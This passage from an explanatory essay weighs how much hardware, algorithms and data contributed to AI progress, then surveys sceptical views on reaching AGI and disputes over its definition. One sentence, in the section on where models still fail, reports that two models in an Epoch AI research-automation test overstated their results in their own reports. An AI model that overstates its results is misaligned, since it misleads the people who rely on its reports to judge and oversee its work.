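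In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the cumulative gain on this estimate at 22,000-fold, or about 4.3 orders of magnitude, during a period when raw compute grew by seven. Hardware therefore accounts for 7 of the 11.3 orders of magnitude, or 62%, close to its share in the made-up example above.

At the same rate, the 57 months between GPT-1 and GPT-4 allow about seven halvings, or a 140-fold gain in efficiency. The compute for one training run grew about 250,000-fold over that period. This puts hardware's share at about 72%, or roughly 60–80% across the 95% range for the halving time. Methods and data contributed a lot to pretraining up to GPT-4, but this estimate does not support saying that they did as much as hardware. It leaves out what human feedback added, because post-training does not show up in the loss of a pretrained model.

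Later models were usually also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the year from the effect of size in this estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a critique by Whitfill (2025), who argues that correcting for this could cut the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. On a log scale, that correction would raise hardware's share only from 62% to 68%.

A larger gap in the 2024 estimate is that users care about what a model can do, and loss is only a proxy for it. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with test results. Any one benchmark covers a short stretch of history, because old models all fail it and new ones all pass. So the team gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and looked for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

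score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−a(C − D))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in InstructGPT's reward model. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to zero and its slope to one. The formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 83% for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and 93% for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

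The best models gained about 0.55 points a year. GPT-5 scored slightly more than 0.55 points above GPT-4.5's 2.09, although Epoch AI thinks it took less compute to train. This is good evidence that better methods contributed to the gain, but GPT-5's score comes from its "high" setting, which uses more compute for each answer.

Ho and colleagues used the same data to estimate how fast training was becoming more efficient. Their rates are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Higher rates are to be expected, since benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which the 2024 estimate did not capture. The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues accept is not exactly true. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

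### Savings that grow with scale

All these estimates of efficiency are inferred from models that other people trained for other purposes. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure the gains directly by testing the individual components of a modern model.

They began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time back to an older version: the activation function (the simple formula that each unit applies to its input), the way the network marks word order, the normalisation, the schedule for adjusting parameters and the optimiser. For each change they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the common schedules hardly differed.

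The savings also overlapped. Together, all the changes since the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent design that transformers replaced, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate savings would have given 21.7. Even after adding the likely effect of innovations it could not test, the team estimated a gain of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

They propose that some methods save more compute as models get larger. To test this, they trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers, which lacked most of the refinements made since 2017, at a range of sizes. The modern and retro transformers improved at nearly the same rate as compute grew, so those refinements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale. The LSTMs fell further behind as compute grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to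 reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute that developers were using in 2017 gives a factor of 77, not far from the 60-fold gain that the 2024 study attributes to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

The second scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla correction. The 2020 advice on how to split compute between parameters and training text was nearly right at the model sizes tested, but got steadily worse at larger sizes. Following the Chinchilla rule therefore saves little compute on small runs, and the savings grow with scale.

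Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the gains over an LSTM come out as follows:

| Change | Compute saved | Saving grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer, with parameters and text split by the 2020 rule | 352-fold | Yes |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other changes counted, including mixtures of experts | about 2.6-fold | No, or assumed not |
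| Together | 3,360-fold | |

On a log scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total, and the total covers about four fifths of the 22,000-fold gain. That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues left better data out of the table because they found a published estimate of at most threefold for it but considered it too uncertain.

This makes the division between hardware and methods much less clear than the worked example suggests. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, saved a factor of about 8 in compute at the scale of the small experiments and about 350 at the scale of 2023. The saving grew because developers used more compute, without any further invention. The extra compute would also have achieved much less with LSTMs. A large part of the progress therefore came from the combination, and whether an analyst attributes it to hardware or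 methods depends on the scale chosen for the comparison.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues note that the notable models of this period used about 4.1 times as much compute each year. With that growth, a transformer of unchanged design would seem to gain efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with a transformer of the same design. Some of the steady trend in the 2024 estimate could therefore reflect growth in compute rather than a series of inventions. This also matters for what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

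The result extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. A small error in the slope of either curve would change the figure of 352 a great deal. The result also depends on the baseline, a plain one-layer LSTM. The team chose one layer because it did better in their tests than two, but they left out improved versions of the LSTM that researchers published later. It is also unclear which developers followed the 2020 rule. The direction of the finding seems more certain than its size, because the gap between LSTMs and transformers also widened within the measured range.

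Gwern's guess that recurrent networks would have worked as well with much more compute looks half right on this evidence. They would have kept improving, but the extra compute they needed would have kept growing. MIT FutureTech, the research group to which most of Gundlach's team belongs, has itself argued that hardware was important. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* notes that many of AI's foundational ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s but could not be put into practice for lack of resources, and concludes that algorithms were probably not what held the field back. That conclusion is fair for neural networks in general but harder to apply to the transformer, which appeared only a year before GPT-1.

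### How much came from better text

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) set out to measure the contribution of data, which these experiments had left out. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one openly published collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a later open model. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

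The two then combined training recipes and text collections from different years and trained models on these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss depends on the text, which varied between models. They repeated runs to reduce noise.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times larger, which is the ratio of the two factors. On the log scale used above, data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain, roughly twice as much as the recipes. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a good recipe helped about as much on old text as on new.

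Multiplied together, they give a factor of about 44. That agrees reasonably well with the factor of nearly 100 left over from Karpathy's retraining of a GPT-2-level model, which covers a slightly longer period and includes the effect of using chips more fully.

The experiments were very small, though. 10¹⁹ FLOP is about an eighth of what OpenAI used for GPT-1, and Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not carry over to large models:

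- A small model has little room, so filling it with poor text is costly. A large one has capacity to spare and can probably extract what is useful from a messy collection.
- Strict filtering leaves less text. Developers now train models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule calls for. With a heavily filtered collection, they would have to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results than using more text of lower average quality.
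- Much research on model design was never aimed at saving compute. Large runs tend to break down, because the adjustments to the parameters explode or shrink to nothing, or memory runs out. Stabler designs and more economical ways of handling long texts made those runs possible in the first place, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP gives them almost no credit for it.

The last point is similar to what Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Some of the most valuable methods let developers use more hardware, and small experiments tend to undervalue them. The two studies differ on data, for which Gundlach and colleagues used an upper limit of threefold and Patel and Han measured twelvefold. Both may be right, since the studies cover different years and score models differently, but the difference suggests that estimates that leave out data miss a large effect.

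Better data may also become harder to find. The web is not growing fast enough to supply ever more text, and filtering can improve a fixed supply only to a limited extent. Developers already rely heavily on synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models. Patel and Han did not test how well synthetic data works.

### Hooker's case against relying on scale

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become unreliable. She also argues that simply enlarging models now brings declining returns.

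Part of Hooker's evidence is that newer small models keep outperforming older large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperforms Falcon 180B, from 2023, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. She also notes that researchers can often delete a large share of a trained network's parameters with little effect on its performance, which suggests that training uses the extra size very inefficiently. As she explains it, a network learns common patterns early, and much of the added capacity then goes into memorising rare cases. Instruction tuning, better data, chain-of-thought and letting a model look things up have all brought large gains for little or no extra pretraining compute.

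The gap between Meta's small model and Falcon is smaller in FLOP than in parameters. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the six-operations rule, Meta's model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. A fivefold saving in less than a year is still impressive, but much of the difference in size reflects a decision to train a small model for longer.

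A smaller model can also get some of its ability from a larger one. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written in December 2024, lists several models that had caught up with larger predecessors. Google described its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro as broadly level with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks. Anthropic had also promised a Claude 3.5 Opus but had not released it. According to SemiAnalysis, the company had trained it successfully but used it to write training data for Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Claude 3 Opus cost customers five times as much per token as Sonnet, so a company that can transfer most of the ability to the cheaper model has little reason to sell the expensive one. If SemiAnalysis is right, producing Sonnet took more compute than its own training run used.

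Hooker and Gwern mostly agree that large models use their extra capacity to learn rare cases, but Gwern thinks these cases are worth almost any amount of compute, while Hooker thinks there must be ways to learn them with less. The disappointment over GPT-4.5 fitted Hooker's argument well. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the model could not match a smaller Claude model at coding. But OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so pretraining itself was not running out of gains. It is hard to tell whether larger runs or better methods brought that improvement, because OpenAI publishes no compute figures.

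### Anthropic's models under 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to IT之家's report of his statement, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability. Some took considerably less. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, gave the same information in an article published that day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan and McCandlish are first and second author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, so neither is likely to underrate compute.

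10²⁶ FLOP is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which is three and a half years older. If the trend in the efficiency estimates above continued after GPT-4, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every eight months, methods and data would have brought a gain of about 38-fold by the autumn of 2026. Compute rose at most fivefold, so hardware's share of the combined gain would be about 30%, compared with 72% from GPT-1 to GPT-4. This calculation is rough, because it extends an old trend well beyond the period it came from and GPT-4's figure is uncertain. But the numbers would have to be very different for hardware to have contributed more than methods and data to these models. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives 60% or 80% as a guess for algorithmic progress's share of overall AI progress, with larger training runs and spending on data supplying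 the rest.

Kaplan gives the same explanation. According to the fullest published summary of his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks algorithms have improved so fast over the past few years that they have been the main cause of the growth in ability. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

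"Most" allows for important exceptions, and Anthropic has not said which models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter passes on McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training, which rules out one way the statement could mislead. Another, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the statement. If they did, the best models might still be the ones with the most compute.

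Anthropic also made the disclosure as part of an argument about regulation. California's law on frontier AI applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic wants a threshold of 10²⁵, so it has a reason to stress how much a smaller run can achieve. But there is also reason to believe McCandlish, because the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules and he accepts that publishing the figures helps competitors.

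McCandlish still calls compute an important basis for AI research, and Kaplan says it is perhaps the most important resource, because developers need enormous amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024.

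## The view that larger versions of current systems will not reach general intelligence

Researchers who credit hardware and those who credit better methods mostly expect current systems to lead to AGI eventually if developers keep adding compute, data and better training. Other researchers think AGI needs a different kind of system, because language models lack something that neither a bigger computer nor more efficient training can supply. They disagree about what is missing, but almost none of them thinks hardware will stop mattering.

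The narrow form of this claim is that pretraining ever larger models on ever more text will not be enough to reach general intelligence. The broad form is that nothing built around a language model will be enough, even with reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and access to other software. The narrow claim has become hard to test directly because every leading developer now does much more than pretrain.

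### What AI researchers said in 2025

People who say that experts doubt scaling usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. It appeared in March 2025 in a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

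The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of survey respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the result as the opinion of 475 researchers about large language models, but the survey question covered all current approaches. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. The 76% is therefore probably not a share of all 475 but of those who chose to answer questions about AGI, who may hold stronger opinions than the rest.

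"Current approaches" already included the first reasoning models. OpenAI had released o1 six months earlier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 in January. AAAI's chapter on reasoning cites the R1 paper. According to The Decoder, the panel took such models into account and still found current systems weak at long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. So the respondents were rejecting early versions of roughly the systems that the broad claim covers. They had not seen models work on a task for hours.

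### LeCun: text is the wrong material

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, holds the broad version of this view. Brown University (2026) reports an April lecture in which he said the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence and called this "complete BS".

LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. A system with a world model can plan by running several possible actions through it, comparing the predicted results and taking the action that leads closest to its goal. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models with a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A network with this design turns a scene into a compact summary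 and predicts the next summary. It does not predict every pixel, because much of the detail in a video, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and unimportant.

His argument about data comes with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reproduces. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

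16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in as much raw data by sight as the largest models take in from text, even though a person would need thousands of years to read that text. LeCun concludes from this that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. One second of video looks much like the next, so a terabyte of visual data contains far less new information than a terabyte of text. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still grow up to reason normally. They can touch, hear and move about, which fits a different argument in AAAI's chapter on embodied AI. According to that argument, a system that only observes, whether through text or video, learns which things occur together but cannot test what its own actions cause. If so, replacing text with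 video would not be enough either.

By October 2026, LeCun accepted that language models are good at coding and mathematics. Nam reports that he pointed instead to robots and self-driving cars as evidence of what they lack. In *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, Jo (2026) summarises his forecast that the next breakthrough will come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world, not from ever-larger language models. This approach still needs a lot of hardware. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, and processing video takes a lot of computation.

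### Sutton, Sutskever and Chollet: learning in the wrong way

Supporters of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, so his doubts about language models surprised many of them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen. He argued that because the model has no goal in the world, nothing that happens there can show that it said the wrong thing. An animal, by contrast, acts, sees the result and adjusts throughout its life.

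Sutton was unsure whether language models follow his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also rely on the limited supply of knowledge that people have written down. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Hardware would matter to these systems as much as he thought in 2019, since more computation lets a program learn from more experience.

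Many people in the industry take Ilya Sutskever's change of position more seriously, because he led research at OpenAI while it was scaling up GPT. He now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do.

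Sutskever thinks the main problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, only more so. He also pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

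The usual reply is that people do not start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains. In Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between two invented characters, the believer makes this reply. Sutskever accepts it for sight and movement, which are hundreds of millions of years old. He doubts that it explains how quickly people learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. His doubt seems fair, though those skills may draw on older abilities.

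François Chollet, a former Google engineer, built a test around the same complaint. He sees intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so he thinks a test should contain tasks that nobody could have practised. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), released in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people solve nearly all of the puzzles. In a 2025 talk, Chollet said that base language models had grown about 50,000-fold since he released the test, while their scores had risen from zero to only about 10%.

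Chollet wants to combine the pattern recognition of neural networks with a search for short programs that explain the examples. Searching takes a lot of compute, so hardware still matters, but he would judge a system partly by how little compute it needs.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who was on the AAAI panel, gave Live Science a more technical reason. Current approaches train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass from input to output through a fixed number of steps. Russell argues that such circuits represent many concepts badly. They have to be enormous to capture a concept even roughly, and they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. He says this is why ordinary players can use unusual strategies to beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. The argument applies less directly to reasoning models. A model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can take as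 many steps as the problem needs, even though each token comes from one pass through a fixed circuit.

### Marcus: reliability, and rules outside the model

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than two decades that neural networks need help from symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic like those in ordinary software. A network calculates plausible answers, which are sometimes false. In March 2022, he wrote in an essay that deep learning was hitting a wall and that neither networks nor symbols would be enough alone.

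Marcus now thinks the industry has quietly accepted this. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he says that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with traditional programming while still telling the public that they are merely making the models larger. He blames ego, and also money, because a simple story attracts investors more easily. Critics have interests of their own too, since LeCun, Sutskever and Chollet have all founded companies to pursue alternatives.

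In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus applies the argument about reliability to the best-known chart of AI progress, from the evaluation group METR. The chart shows the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a person would need to do them. By May 2026, that length had reached 16 hours. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, that the chart covers only software, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers. He also calls it a fallacy to extend the curve indefinitely, like expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling it until college.

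### What the mathematics of 2026 disproved

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it published a document with over 300 mathematical results, which Alberto's *Audience at a Magic Show* describes as being at different stages of checking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* covers three more results from 26 October: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension; a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a presumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain kind of problem; and a proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, which is half of another Millennium problem.

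On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and has passed several independent checks.

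Test scores rose just as unexpectedly. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), he reports that they had reached 94% by September.

Several specific arguments did not survive this. In 2023, LeCun argued that language models were bound to fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

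(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The calculation is right, but it assumes that mistakes are never caught. Reasoning models often detect their own errors and backtrack, and when they write proofs in Lean, the proof checker rejects the invalid steps they miss.

Patel's invented sceptic made two claims that were reasonable in December 2023. The first was that reinforcement learning could bring out abilities a model already had, but no one had shown that it could add new ones. The second was that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ FLOP and far more text than exists. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a billionth of that estimate. But the estimate assumed 2023 methods on a larger scale, and it failed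 largely because developers found other ways to improve their models. Its failure is therefore weak evidence for pure scaling.

Live Science's 2025 article cites stagnating models, scores that had levelled off and the absence of GPT-5, all of which was out of date within months. IT之家 also mentions an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind that language models cannot make the creative leaps of human genius, and would need simulated physical experience to develop the right intuition. This now looks wrong for mathematics, at least if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a creative leap.

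Marcus (2026) does not accept these results as evidence of AGI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and that an AGI would not have needed that guidance. The proof has also taught mathematicians little so far. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he himself called it unreadable.

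The stronger part of Marcus's case is about mathematics as a subject. Every answer in mathematics can be checked easily and reliably, unlike the results of most work, so a model can practise against Lean millions of times without a person marking its answers. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus writes that OpenAI's system might be a real step towards AGI or might only be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, with no generality at all. We cannot tell which from results in mathematics alone.

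In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson has lost patience with replies of this kind. He describes a "shell game" in which sceptics say that no one ever doubted AI could manage its latest achievement, then name another as the real test, which AI passes a year later. The complaint is fair to people who would once have accepted the solution of a Millennium problem as proof. It is less fair to LeCun, who has been asking for world models for years, or to Sutton, because neither ever made proving hard theorems the test.

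### Where the strongest models still fail

Critics now argue mostly from the mistakes that models make despite such achievements. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The team built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

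The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Random errors would explain much of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The choice of questions also works against the models. The same five models solved every family at least once, so the result does not show that they lack the ability to solve these problems. It does support Marcus on reliability, because a person who can prove theorems rarely miscounts mugs, and an employer cannot easily predict which simple step a model will get wrong.

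Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. That fits LeCun's view that these systems are weakest outside language. But only 16 of the 544 questions concern common sense and basic physics, so the exam mostly shows that models are poor at visual perception and tests very little of what a world model is supposed to provide.

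A second test addresses Sutskever's concern more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

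This was a single, hard task. Epoch AI compared the models' work with an idea that had already succeeded, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match it. Still, the contrast with mathematics is striking, and a difference in feedback may explain part of it. Lean checks definitively whether each step of a proof is valid. Training experiments are slow and expensive, and their results are often ambiguous, so researchers have to judge which idea to test next.

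Ordinary work inside AI companies gives similar evidence. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task can be before models fail more than one time in five. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. On METR's benchmark, the equivalent for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 was four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because they need tasks that a computer can mark. His figures are stronger evidence against forecasts of rapid progress than against the possibility of AGI, since a low success rate can still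 rise.

Sutton's and Sutskever's central criticisms have held up better over the year than the claims about long reasoning. Solving a famous problem after an enormous amount of training does not show that a model learns efficiently, or that it can keep learning from its own work once people are using it.

### Whether reasoning models count as scaling

Both sides say the progress since 2024 supports their view. In a February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever new methods "don't matter much" (in Infobae's Spanish, "no importan demasiado") compared with computing power, data and length of training. He sees reinforcement learning as one more thing to scale, because its results also improve steadily as developers spend more on it. Marcus sees the same systems as the hybrid he proposed in 2022.

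OpenAI's o3 scored between 76% and 88% on ARC in December 2024, depending on how much compute it used per puzzle. Chollet accepted the result as a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said that GPT-4 could not have achieved it with any amount of extra compute. On this account, reasoning models were a new idea that made additional hardware useful again. His organisation has since released harder tests because o3 still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

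Marcus's strongest evidence is the harness, the software that passes requests to a model, carries out the actions it outputs and controls what information it receives. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code behind Claude Code, its programming assistant. Infobae cites a study by two universities that classed 98.4% of the code as infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs an action, the program carries it out and the cycle repeats. The Infobae writer, who builds such systems for companies, says that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would stray from its task, and that rules outside the model correct such failures.

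But lines of code are a poor measure of where the ability comes from, because the count leaves out the parameters, which hold what a model has learned. Infobae also notes that programmers of 1980s expert systems wrote down a specialist's knowledge as rules, whereas a modern harness manages permissions, tools and memory and contains no knowledge of the subject. Lean plays a similar part in mathematics. It can check a proof but something else has to find one, which is why nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean after it had been available for about a decade. Marcus is right that nobody merely enlarges models any more, but symbolic techniques have a much smaller role than many researchers expected. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question thought that at least half of the techniques required for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

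Sutton's position is harder to judge. A model that attempts proofs and adjusts to a checker's verdicts has a goal and learns from the consequences of its own actions, which is much of what he asked for. But the model starts from human text, and its training with the checker normally stops before release. The success of this method therefore supports his belief in learning from experience but counts against his expectation that imitating people first would lead nowhere.

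The respondents to the AAAI survey cannot as easily claim that reasoning models are the missing idea, because those models were already among the "current approaches" they doubted. How much tools contribute is less settled. A developer could test this by running the same model on the same problems with and without tools, and then putting an older model in the same harness. Kelly and colleagues did part of this by testing models without outside tools. Outsiders cannot work out what tools contributed to the mathematical results because, as Marcus complained in October, OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor how often the system failed.

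## The view that AGI is too vaguely specified

Amodei, Marcus and LeCun disagree about what AGI will take, and they may not mean the same thing by it. That is a problem for the claim that AGI needs more hardware, meaning that it requires some minimum amount of compute that developers have not yet reached. Someone could refute the claim by building an AGI with less than that minimum, or support it by showing that today's largest systems fall short of AGI for lack of compute. Both require a rule for deciding which systems count as AGI, and researchers do not share one.

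The choice of definition for AGI can settle the claim by itself. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). If he is right, the hardware of 2023 was already enough. But nobody has built AGI if it has to do every job better than people do, and under that definition the claim is still open.

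People who call AGI too vague may be making any of three separate complaints: that researchers disagree about what it means, that the term does not refer to a single thing, or that companies use it for their own ends. A committee could settle the disagreement by picking a definition, but that would not help if general intelligence is not one thing.

### People mean different things by it

In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay for the journal Science, Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote that AI researchers dispute what AGI means, "or whether it means anything coherent at all". She noted that large companies and governments are meanwhile making decisions based on what they think AGI will entail. She declined to give her own definition when the host of Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* asked for one.

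The meaning of AGI has also changed over time. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Most current definitions leave out physical abilities, which makes them easier to meet, but the intellectual standard has risen. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in ABC News' *Tech companies want to build artificial general intelligence* in 2024 that people 20 years earlier would happily have accepted GPT-4 as generally intelligent, but "now that AI can do that, people want to change the test".

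Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues give the fullest academic version of the complaint in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who all say they are working towards AGI fail to notice that they have different goals. People also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, often because they hold different values, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such disagreement can be productive as long as everyone knows it is going on.

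The trap most relevant to hardware is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "supercharging bad science". Almost any result can seem to support a claim if nobody has said beforehand which result would count against it. They distinguish exploratory research, which looks for patterns, from confirmatory research, which tests a stated prediction, and they think AI papers often present exploratory research as confirmatory. Pachocki's list of what OpenAI's models could do at each level of loss is exploratory.

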